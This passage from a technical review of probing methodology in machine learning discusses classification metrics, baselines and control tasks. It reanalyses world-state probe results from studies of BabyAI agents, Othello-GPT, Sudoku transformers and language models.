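McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the two metrics based on which mistakes matter rather than how rare the class is. If someone will act only on the top of the list, mistakes there deserve more weight. If the aim is to compare models with no particular application in mind, they see no reason to value one correction above another. Most probing studies are of this kind. A researcher who wants to know whether activations distinguish keys from other cells has little reason to weight mistakes at the top of the list five times as heavily, so their argument supports using ROC-AUC. But the researcher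 still needs precision to tell whether a map drawn from the probe's predictions would be mostly right.

McDermott and colleagues also found that AUPRC can hide poor performance where a class is rare. In one simulation they used two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases, and repeatedly picked the best of several small random changes to the ranking. Picking by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group but worsened it in the 1% group, while picking by ROC-AUC improved both. On real datasets the pattern was clear only where the groups' prevalences differed strongly. In a grid world, the groups could be two rooms, one of which contains keys more often. Although mAP gives keys and balls equal weight, it doesn't give equal weight to keys in different rooms.

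### Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy

Other studies handle class imbalance with metrics that still use the probe's top answer for each input. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each class. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses macro-F1 to evaluate probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The probes predict, for each square, whether and how the agent will later step onto it or push a box off it. On many boards the right answer for most squares is "never", so accuracy would have the same problem as with empty cells in BabyAI.

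Two formulas are called macro-F1. One takes the mean of the classes' F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the ten-cell example they give 0.51 and 0.54. The gap can be much larger, and *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. It recommends the mean of F1 scores, because the other formula can give misleadingly high scores to classifiers that strongly favour some classes.

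Balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of recall over the K classes. If a probe's answers are unrelated to the true classes, its balanced accuracy averages 1/K, however often it gives each answer. Macro-F1 has no fixed chance level. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024), its chance level is at most 1/K, and it reaches 1/K only when the classifier predicts each class as often as that class occurs. Always answering "empty" in the ten-cell example gives a macro-F1 of 0.27.

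Balanced accuracy is less sensitive to false alarms for rare classes. When classifying only whether a cell contains the ball, the ball probe has a recall of 0.9 for "ball" and 0.95 for "no ball", so its balanced accuracy is 0.925. Its F1 for "ball" is 0.49 because F1 also depends on precision, which is low.

The table compares the scores for the ten-cell example. Accuracy separates the two probes least.

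| | Probe in the example | Always "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Macro-F1 (mean of F1 scores) | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| mAP | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Mean ROC-AUC | 0.87 | 0.50 |

### Good rankings with the wrong threshold

AP and ROC-AUC depend only on the order in which a probe ranks the cases of a class, whereas accuracy, F1 and exact match depend on the class it predicts. The two kinds of score can therefore differ widely. Suppose a probe gives every key a probability of 0.4 for "key" and 0.6 for "empty", every ball 0.4 for "ball" and 0.6 for "empty", and every empty cell 0.95 for "empty". Its probabilities separate the classes perfectly, with the true cases of each class ranked first, so mAP is 1. But "empty" is the most probable class for every cell, so the usual rule of predicting that class misses every object, and accuracy is 0.70, the same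 as for the constant probe.

Kniazev and Fijalkow found a real case of this in their Sudoku transformer. They trained probes for the digits present in each row, column or box at the marker after the clues, then applied them without retraining to later tokens, as the model filled in the grid. Exact match fell steadily towards zero, but ROC-AUC stayed at about 1.0 throughout for layers 4 to 7 and dipped only to about 0.98 for layer 8. The fall in exact match alone would usually suggest that the model had stopped tracking the board or had begun to encode it differently.

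A linear probe outputs yes when w · x + b is above zero, where x is the activation, w the weights and b a constant. Changing b raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it changes the outputs without changing the order of the scores. The high ROC-AUC therefore means that w still separates present digits from absent ones, and that the exact-match failures come from a threshold that is no longer set correctly.

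Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute this to the grid filling up. The probes learned b on sparse boards, and by the end almost every digit is present in almost every row, column and box. This can't be the full explanation, because the mid-layer probes made no errors on the original boards, so present digits scored above the threshold and absent ones below it. If the scores had not changed, more present digits would only have meant more correct yes answers. The scores must have moved relative to the threshold, possibly because the later activations belong to tokens that place digits, whereas the probes learned from the marker. Layer 8 fits this account. Near the end, its mean squared error approaches 1, the value for a probe that is confidently wrong almost every time.

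A ROC-AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold would work at each stage of the puzzle, but the same threshold may not work at every stage. A simple check would be to keep w fixed, refit only b at each stage, and measure exact match on other puzzles.

ROC-AUC was also a better choice than AP for this experiment. Late in a puzzle, a digit might be present in 95% of cases. Constant scores would then give an AP of 0.95 for "present", which looks almost perfect, but a ROC-AUC of only 0.5.

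## Baselines and what the BabyAI scores show

What a probe's score shows can depend on the baseline, which is the score of a simpler predictor. In GoToLocal, Yun and colleagues trained a probe to predict the type of every cell, and it reaches an mAP of 64.4% on the Missing-State model. This is much higher than the 24.4% that the same kind of probe gets on an untrained model, which suggests that training taught the model a lot about the board. However, it is lower than the 82.2% from a predictor that ignores the model and repeats the first board.

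Four baselines are useful for world-state probes: an untrained copy of the model, a copy of the first state, a probe on the vectors that enter the transformer, and a predictor that sees only the input. Each rules out a different explanation of a high score.

### Untrained models

In the random-initialisation baseline, a probe can score well above chance, because random layers scramble the input without erasing all of it and the probe can learn to undo some of the scrambling. If the trained model scores no higher than the untrained copy, training has not made the feature easier for the probe to read.

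*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) studies transformers that read the digits of a whole number n and write the digits of n/2 if n is even, or of 3n + 1 if n is odd. In base 8, the remainder of n after division by 8 is the last digit of n, so linear probes recover it as well from an untrained encoder (the part of the network that reads the input), or from the raw digits, as from a trained encoder. Only features that combine several digits, such as the first digit of the result, are easier to decode after training. Gomezjurado Gonzalez concludes that probes on such tasks need both a random network and the raw input as baselines.

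In BabyAI, the untrained network is a weak baseline. The Complete-State model has the current board in its input, but before training, probes on its activations find the agent's cell only 10.2% of the time. Yun and colleagues correctly infer that the network doesn't preserve the board automatically, but a trained model could beat this baseline by more than 50 points on Board-Type just by passing on the first board unchanged.

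### Copying the first state

The initial-state baseline measures how accurate a prediction would be if it just copied the first state. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used it on short texts that list the contents of seven beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Linear probes on two language models, BART and T5, got 75.0% and 75.5% of the beakers exactly right. Copying the first state got 62.7%, an untrained network got 64.9%, and always naming the most frequent final state got 32.4%.

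On transcripts of text-based games, predicting the most frequent state was the strongest of these baselines at 81.8%, while copying scored 74.1%. The strongest baseline therefore depends on the data, and researchers should measure a probe's improvement over whichever baseline scores highest.

Even a clear lead over copying can be misleading. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) reanalysed the beaker results. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker's contents had not changed from the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had become empty, which can be predicted from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without any record of what was in it. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases but in only 3.1% of the rest. Almost all of its lead over copying came from the emptied beakers. Kim and Schuster leave open whether the models really failed to track the other beakers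 or whether the set-up was at fault.

### Probes on the state encoder

In the BabyAI models, a small network called the state encoder compresses each board into one vector before the transformer layers receive it. Yun and colleagues trained probes on this vector too. The vector describes the current board in the Complete-State model but always the first board in the Missing-State model. If a probe does better on the transformer's activations than on this vector, the layers have either brought in information from other tokens, such as the actions, or put the board into a more readable form.

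Language models have a similar starting point in the token embedding, the vector a model looks up for each token before its first layer. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 language models for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. About 70% of the signal they found at the word's own tokens was already in the embedding, so the layers added relatively little.

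### Predictors that see only the input

Acharya and colleagues also built a baseline that doesn't use the model. This word-only floor is the best score among several simple predictors given only facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains, but not their order.

They used it to test how much a model encodes about a word's last letter when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The probe averaged 54.8% accuracy at the end of a neutral sentence containing the word, and 94.5% after a question about the last letter. Relative to the majority baseline, which always names the most common answer, the neutral sentence retained half of the signal (0.503). But the word-only floor was 55.2%, and relative to that floor, the neutral sentence retained practically none of the signal (−0.009).

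The floor also exposed a flaw in a task that involves counting how often a letter occurs in a word. Probes beat the floor in only 2 of the 16 models, because long words had higher counts and length alone predicted the answer 43.9% of the time. Acharya and colleagues then chose words so that the answer could not be guessed from length, repeated letters or the queried letter, and probes beat the new floor in 14 models.

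An order-blind baseline applies the same idea to events, using which events occurred and how often, but not their order. In a 2026 experiment, the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B processed about 4,000 simulated sessions with a login system, in which three failed attempts lock the account. Order can matter because logging in and then out leaves a session in a different state from logging out and then in. In the cases where order matters, an order-blind predictor can do no better than predict the state in which sessions with those events most often end, which is right 60.4% of the time. A linear probe on the model's activations was right 80.8% of the time, so the activations reflect order. Despite this average, the probe could not distinguish an account with two failed attempts from a locked one among these cases (50.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%).

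An input-only baseline has to be limited. In BabyAI, a predictor with the full input and enough capacity could simulate the game and score 100%, which would not count against the model. The baseline should therefore use the same kind of probe on the raw input, or leave out some of the information in the input, such as the order of events.

### The GoToLocal scores

The table gives GoToLocal scores in percent, with accuracy for Agent-Loc (the agent's cell) and mAP for the rest. Each score for a probe on transformer activations is the highest across layers.

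| | Agent-Loc | Board-Type | Board-Color | Neighbor-Type | Neighbor-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the first state | 7.4 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 39.8 | 23.2 |
| Missing-State, untrained | 10.2 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Missing-State, state encoder | 26.6 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 33.2 |
| Missing-State, trained | 99.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Complete-State, untrained | 10.2 | 27.4 | 21.2 | 47.7 | 31.7 |
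| Complete-State, state encoder | 100.0 | 73.0 | 78.7 | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Complete-State, trained | 97.8 | 56.6 | 48.5 | 84.4 | 83.4 |

The Missing-State model's strongest result is on the agent's location. The best baseline there is the probe on the state encoder, at 26.6%. Like copying, this probe uses only the first board, but it can learn where agents tend to be some steps after a given start. The trained model still scores 73 points higher.

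The Missing-State model also does well on the cells around the agent, beating the highest baseline in each column by 27 points for type and 42 for colour. Copying is a weak baseline here, apparently because it repeats the block around the agent's starting cell, and the untrained model beats it on both scores. Predicting these cells correctly requires information about where the agent is now and what was there on the first board, so these scores are evidence that the activation combines the two.

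An input-only baseline is missing. The bot takes shortest paths, so the starting cell, the target named in the instruction and the number of steps already narrow down where the agent can be. None of the baselines in the table uses all three. A fairer baseline would train a probe on the first board, the instruction and the count of each action. It would probably score well below 99.5%, because the order of actions matters. An agent that starts facing right, moves forward, turns left and moves forward again ends up one cell to the right and one up. If it turns left first and then moves forward twice, it ends up two cells up.

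### Is the first board enough?

Yun and colleagues conclude that carrying over the initial state is not sufficient, even for the whole board. They cite the probe on the Missing-State encoder, which gets 41.7% for Board-Type and 46.6% for Board-Color, well below the trained model's 64.4% and 67.4%.

Their own initial-state baseline contradicts this, since copying the same first board scores 82.2% and 80.1%. The encoder probe does worse because it first has to recover the board from a compressed vector. If it could do that perfectly, it could copy the board and match the baseline. The 41.7% therefore reflects how much of the first board this probe can read from the vector, not how useful the first board is.

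The Complete-State encoder also scores lower than copying an outdated board, reaching only 73.0% and 78.7%. Yet its vector describes the current board, so a perfect readout would get every cell right, and Yun and colleagues call its score an upper bound. The comparison even favours the probes, since copying gives no graded probabilities, which lowers its mAP.

A rough estimate shows where copying loses points. The task in GoToLocal is only to walk to an object, so objects should rarely move. Copying is then wrong about two cells, the one the agent started in and the one it is in now. Its AP would be close to 0 for "agent" and close to 1 for the other types. The mean would be about 80% if five types count and 83% if six do, and the reported 82.2% falls in this range. (For colour, the estimate would depend on how the metric treats the agent and empty cells, which the paper doesn't explain.)

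If this is right, a predictor that copied the first board and moved the agent to the cell the location probe predicts would be nearly perfect on Board-Type. A probe can locate the agent almost every time from the Missing-State model's activation at the newest action token, the only token it reads, but that activation contains only a partial record of the objects. The model may still have access to the rest, because the first board stays in its context and attention can retrieve parts of it when needed.

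The scores still support a narrower claim, that the transformer layers contribute something, because more of the current board is readable at the action token than in the encoder's vector. Part of the 22.7-point gain in Board-Type comes from the agent alone. With six types, raising the AP for "agent" from 0 to 1 would add 16.7 points. The agent's actual contribution must be smaller, because the encoder probe already finds the agent some of the time.

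### The MiniBossLevel scores

Yun and colleagues report no state-encoder probes for MiniBossLevel.

| | Agent-Loc | Board-Type | Board-Color | Neighbor-Type | Neighbor-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the first state | 19.1 | 78.5 | 85.1 | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Missing-State, untrained | 15.8 | 26.3 | 32.5 | 49.9 | 35.2 |
| Missing-State, trained | 99.0 | 61.6 | 41.1 | 74.7 | 47.1 |
| Complete-State, untrained | 19.5 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 49.7 | 35.1 |
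| Complete-State, trained | 99.7 | 66.9 | 44.4 | 98.5 | 71.9 |

The Missing-State model again does well on the agent's location and on the types of the cells around it, but much worse on colour. On Board-Color, the trained model beats its untrained copy by only 8.6 points and trails copying by 44 points. Yun and colleagues say that both trained models significantly outperform the random baselines, but the Missing-State model's margins on colour are small, and the tables include no measure of spread over repeated runs.

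Which model encodes more of the whole board also depends on the level. In GoToLocal, the Missing-State model encodes more. Yun and colleagues suggest that the Complete-State model can look up the current board in its context, so the action token doesn't need to store it. The same should hold in MiniBossLevel, but there the Complete-State model scores higher on all five measures. They attribute this to the more complex layout, which makes the current board harder to infer without seeing it. Both explanations are plausible, but they predict opposite results, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

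The next table gives the Missing-State model's lead over each baseline in percentage points.

| Lead over | Agent-Loc | Board-Type | Board-Color | Neighbor-Type | Neighbor-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal: untrained model | +89.3 | +40.0 | +47.7 | +27.4 | +43.3 |
| GoToLocal: state encoder | +72.9 | +22.7 | +20.8 | +28.6 | +41.9 |
| GoToLocal: copying | +92.1 | −17.8 | −12.7 | +35.4 | +51.9 |
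| MiniBossLevel: untrained model | +83.2 | +35.3 | +8.6 | +24.8 | +11.9 |
| MiniBossLevel: copying | +79.9 | −16.9 | −44.0 | +39.8 | +22.9 |

The BabyAI scores support the claim that training makes the board more decodable for every target, though only weakly for colour in MiniBossLevel. They also support the claim that the model's activations track the agent and its surroundings, whichever of the study's baselines is used for comparison. The whole-board scores are not evidence that the activations track the whole board, because copying the first board scores higher in both levels.

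### Scoring only the cells that changed

Scoring changed and unchanged cells separately, as Xu and colleagues do for language models' grids, would remove most of the advantage of copying. Copying has zero accuracy on the changed cells by definition, and its mAP falls to chance.

Kim and Schuster made this split in a test of language models' answers. The models received a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by operations such as moving an object to another box. One model, Flan-T5, was consistently right about boxes whose contents matched the first description and consistently wrong about the others. It mostly repeated the first description, and an overall average would have partly hidden this.

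*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same world for probes. There are 100 possible objects and at most three in a box, so always answering "not in this box" is right at least 97% of the time. The paper therefore also reports accuracy on only the objects mentioned in the text. The probes read CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token of an unfinished sentence about one box. Probes for whether an object is in that box were right almost 90% of the time, with chance at 50%. Probes for which box an object is in, if any, stayed below 30%, with chance at about 12%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep a record of all the boxes and gathers the contents of one when the text requires them. The BabyAI models may work similarly, since most of their scores are higher for the agent's surroundings than for the whole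 board.

In GoToLocal, a score for changed cells would add little. If only the agent moves, the two changed cells are its starting cell and its current cell. A predictor that always marks the starting cell as empty gets half of the changed cells right, and the location score already covers the current cell. MiniBossLevel would be a better test because the agent there also picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. The cells where an object has appeared or disappeared would be the most informative. Researchers should also report scores for unchanged cells, since a probe that predicted changes everywhere could otherwise score well.

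### Training without instructions

Yun and colleagues also trained both models on GoToLocal without the language instructions. All scores fell, and colour fell most.

| | Agent-Loc | Board-Type | Board-Color | Neighbor-Type | Neighbor-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-State, with instructions | 99.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Missing-State, without | 88.1 | 44.3 | 21.4 | 62.0 | 40.9 |
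| Complete-State, with instructions | 97.8 | 56.6 | 48.5 | 84.4 | 83.4 |
| Complete-State, without | 72.2 | 39.2 | 20.3 | 63.5 | 42.9 |

Without instructions, Board-Color is about as low as in the untrained models (19.7% and 21.2%). Yun and colleagues attribute this to types and colours occurring only in the instructions. But the board the models receive also gives each cell's type and colour, so copying it scores 80.1% on colour without any instruction.

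A better explanation is that the models keep information that helps them predict the next action. Colour matters only for finding the object that the instruction names, so it is useless without an instruction. The agent still has to avoid obstacles, which is consistent with Board-Type staying well above the untrained level. The drop in location is harder to explain this way, though the starting direction may be part of the reason. If the input leaves it out, as the description of cells by type and colour suggests, the Missing-State model has to infer which way the agent is facing, and information about the target would help.

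The experiment therefore supports the claim that the training task affects which features are decodable. It doesn't show that language itself matters, because removing the instruction also removes the goal. Replacing each instruction with an arbitrary code number for the target's type and colour would remove the language but keep the goal.

In the fixed-layout experiment, Yun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 trajectories, one on the actions alone and the other on the actions and the instructions. Probes on the actions-only model scored 42.4% for the colours around the agent, compared with 16.7% for the initial-state baseline, although this model never received any information about colour. The colour information must have come from the probe. Because the layout never changes, a probe that can read the agent's position can learn which colours surround each cell.

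Adding instructions raised the scores by 2.2 points for location, 1.0 for whether neighbouring cells are occupied, 5.5 for type and 2.7 for colour. Yun and colleagues describe the gains for type and colour as significantly large, but the colour gain is about the same size as the location gain.

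## How the probe and the target shape the score

A two-layer probe on the Missing-State model scores 64.4% on Board-Type, although the model's input contains enough information for 100%. Yun and colleagues note that the first layout and the actions in BabyAI determine every later layout. The 35.6-point shortfall therefore depends on how easily this kind of probe can extract the board from an activation, and on how the researchers chose to describe the board.

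### The information argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument for language models. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a property T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has R. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected log loss (the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true answer) can't fall below it. A better probe therefore gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

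The same approach leads to the awkward theorem that an activation contains as much information about T as the input does, provided no two inputs produce exactly the same activation. In that case, one could in principle work out the input from the activation. The condition is mild because activations are vectors of real numbers, and two of them are extremely unlikely to match exactly. Computers round these numbers, but that hardly matters in GoToLocal. Listing the agent's cell and the cells, types and colours of eight objects takes fewer than 80 bits, while an activation of 768 numbers has room for 12,288 bits even at 16 bits per number.

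The theorem applies to untrained networks too. With unlimited data, a perfect probe would score 100% on the raw input and on a BabyAI model, both before and after training. The 40-point gap on Board-Type between the trained and untrained Missing-State models therefore measures how much easier training made the board to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the word alone does. But deep probes extracted more from BERT than from fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word about part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues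 attribute such results to finite training data. They suggest that probing research focus on ease of extraction, but leave it to others to define.

### Usable information

One definition comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They limit the observer to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information is the difference:

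I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much lower. Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages that contain the enemy's plans in full. A reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Decryption creates usable information without adding any information in the ordinary sense. The layers of a sequence model can do the same for a board by turning a list of moves into a form that a simple probe can read.

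Usable information can depend heavily on the probe family. In the earlier example, a feature is present when exactly one of two numbers, a and b, is 1. If a and b are each 0 or 1 at random, the mutual information is 1 bit, because the activation determines the feature. The usable information is 0 bits for linear probes, because the best one predicts a probability of 50% every time, and 1 bit for two-layer probes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, where a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information but a linear predictor can use little of it.

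Researchers can estimate usable information by comparing a probe's log loss on unseen data with a constant prediction's. For linear regression with errors of fixed size, usable information is R² times the variance of the target. A richer family of probes can extract more information but needs more data, because the error bound that Xu, Zhao and colleagues derive grows with the family's complexity.

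### Linear and two-layer probes on Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on every layer of Othello-GPT to classify tiles as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate per tile across layers.

| Model | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

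Linear probes show little benefit from training. Their error never falls below 20%, only about six points lower than on an untrained network. Two-layer probes reach 1.7% error at layer 7, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained network.

A more powerful probe can compute more by itself, but the untrained network provides evidence that the two-layer probes did not work out the flipped discs from a record of the moves. Its activations also preserve information about the moves, but the two-layer probe scores only about one point higher than the linear probe there. On the trained network, Li and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of intermediate sums in the probe. They concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

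### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the probe labels for the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games. Their linear probes classify each tile as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player whose turn it is.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy per tile |
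|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Always naming a tile's most likely state at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. (These figures come from a different test set from Li and colleagues', and the baselines differ too, so comparisons are safe only within each study.)

The relabelling works because colour combines two facts in the same way as a and b above. A disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "yours" on an even one. If an activation encodes who owns the disc relative to the current player in one direction, and whether the move is odd or even in another, a two-layer probe can detect the disc's colour but a linear one can't.

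The 75.0% also fits this explanation. A separate linear test told empty from occupied tiles with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step of the first layer. In Li and colleagues' data, 52.95% of tiles are empty. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest at random would therefore be right

0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76

of the time. The linear colour probe does no better, so it apparently learned almost nothing about colour.

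The researchers used the move number to write the new labels, so the labels could be said to contain part of the answer. But the move number is trivial to know, and anyone can use it to convert "mine" and "yours" back into black and white. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. These heads and the team's interventions support the relative description without relying on the probe's labels. Linear probes could also detect which tiles the latest move had flipped, with an F1 of 97.1% at the best layer.

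The first linear probes failed because their targets were absolute colours, black and white. Li and colleagues' evidence that the model represents the board state still holds, but their claim that this representation is essentially nonlinear is true only for those targets.

### Cells, candidates and rows in Sudoku

Kniazev and Fijalkow also got very different scores for the three descriptions of a Sudoku board they tried, although every probe was linear and used the same activations.

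| Question | Number of probes | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81, with nine answers each | about 80% accuracy |
| Is this digit a candidate in this cell? | 729 yes-or-no | 100% exact match per cell |
| Is this digit in this row, column or box? | 243 yes-or-no | 100% exact match |

The study's caption and text differ on which answers must all be right for an exact match in the last row, but this makes no difference because the score is 100%. The probes for cell contents have no "empty" option, so their score presumably covers only cells that contain a clue.

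Candidates follow from rows, columns and boxes by a linear rule. Let r, c and b be 1 if a digit is already in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 otherwise. For an empty cell, the digit is a candidate exactly when

r + c + b < 0.5.

No such rule gives the digit in a cell. Suppose the 5s on a board are in row 1, column 5; row 2, column 2; and row 4, column 1. The top-left cell has a 5 in its row, column and box, but is empty. If two of the 5s move, to row 2, column 1 and row 4, column 2, the same rows, columns and boxes still contain a 5. Even a perfect probe could not distinguish these two boards from the 243 answers alone.

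The directions of the candidate probes suggest that the model builds candidates from the other features. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If each probe's weights were the sum of three equally weighted, perpendicular directions for row, column and box, two probes for the same digit would have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if their cells shared one of these units and 2/3 if they shared two. At layer 6, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 for cells that shared one unit, about 0.65 for cells that shared two, and nearly 0 for cells that shared none.

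The low score for cell contents may be partly due to the activation's size. The activation has 576 dimensions, too few to give each of the 729 possible placements an independent direction, but enough for the 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes. An untrained model would be a useful baseline for the perfect scores, since a random mixture of the clues could already encode some of those facts linearly.

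The same problem may affect BabyAI. Yun and colleagues' board targets use fixed coordinates, but an agent choosing its next turn may need to encode that the grey key is two cells ahead and one to the left. The probe would have to combine this with the agent's position and direction to find the fixed cell. The 64.4% for Board-Type could therefore partly reflect the choice of coordinates, and probes for positions relative to the agent would test this. Researchers who try many targets should confirm the best one on fresh data, because the highest of many scores is partly due to chance.

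### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score can mislead too, if the probe learned the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Alongside the real task, they train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. The only way to learn these labels is to identify each word and memorise its tag. Then

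selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 intermediate sums | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 intermediate sums | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at part-of-speech tagging, but the large two-layer probe is almost as good at predicting arbitrary labels. Its 97.3% tagging accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang made this probe more selective by shrinking it, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not help. They compare probes to craftspeople because a probe's score depends on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation it is given.

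*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes low selectivity to mean that the probe may have used either the relevant structure or something else. Low selectivity does not show that a feature is absent.

World-state studies need a different control, because their inputs are whole sequences that rarely repeat. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies models that track simple states, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. Its control swaps the labels of whole sequences at random. Across three tasks, the control probes score within about 0.003 of a prediction from sequence position alone (0.50, 0.24 and 0.18), while the real probes score at least 0.94. Position therefore cannot explain the high scores. But the control is a weak test of memorisation if the probes are scored on new sequences, because memorising random training labels does not help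 a probe of any size on those sequences.

A control can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation into another run of a language model will succeed. Success is more common for activations from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 ROC-AUC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

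BabyAI's fixed-layout experiment accidentally includes a control task that tests memorisation, because the probe on the actions-only model had to learn the colours by itself. Instructions raised the colour score by 2.7 points, and this gain is the closest equivalent to selectivity.

For coordinates, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces the difference in accuracy with the share of the control error that the real probe removes:

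probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

The control labels here are the true coordinates, shuffled. If the agent is equally likely to be anywhere in a 6 × 6 room, a probe trained on these labels could do no better than guess the centre, with an average error of 3.0 cells. A probe trained on the unshuffled coordinates with an average error of 0.5 cells would score 1 − 0.5/3.0 = 0.83. With squared errors, the measure would be almost the same as R².

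Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that memorise badly.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. The probe can learn these labels more easily when the activations make it easy to tell which word is present. The paper's method, which probes a language model through a prompt, scores 74.48% on the control task, where the labels are random, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggest the opposite.

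### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the true label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The description length also includes the bits needed to give Bob the probe.

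The simpler of their two methods, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1),

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the labels in the next one. Patterns that a probe can learn from few examples give a short code.

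Encoding the first 100 of 1,000 labels for the agent's cell in GoToLocal takes 5.17 bits each, or 517 bits. If the probe then gives each true cell a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels take 137 bits, for a total of 654. If a probe on another layer gives the true cell a probability of only 0.2 for the 400 labels after the first 100, and 0.9 for the last 500, the total is 1,522 bits, although both probes end up equally accurate.

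The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It trains the probe to keep the descriptions of both the weights and the labels short, which removes units the probe doesn't need.

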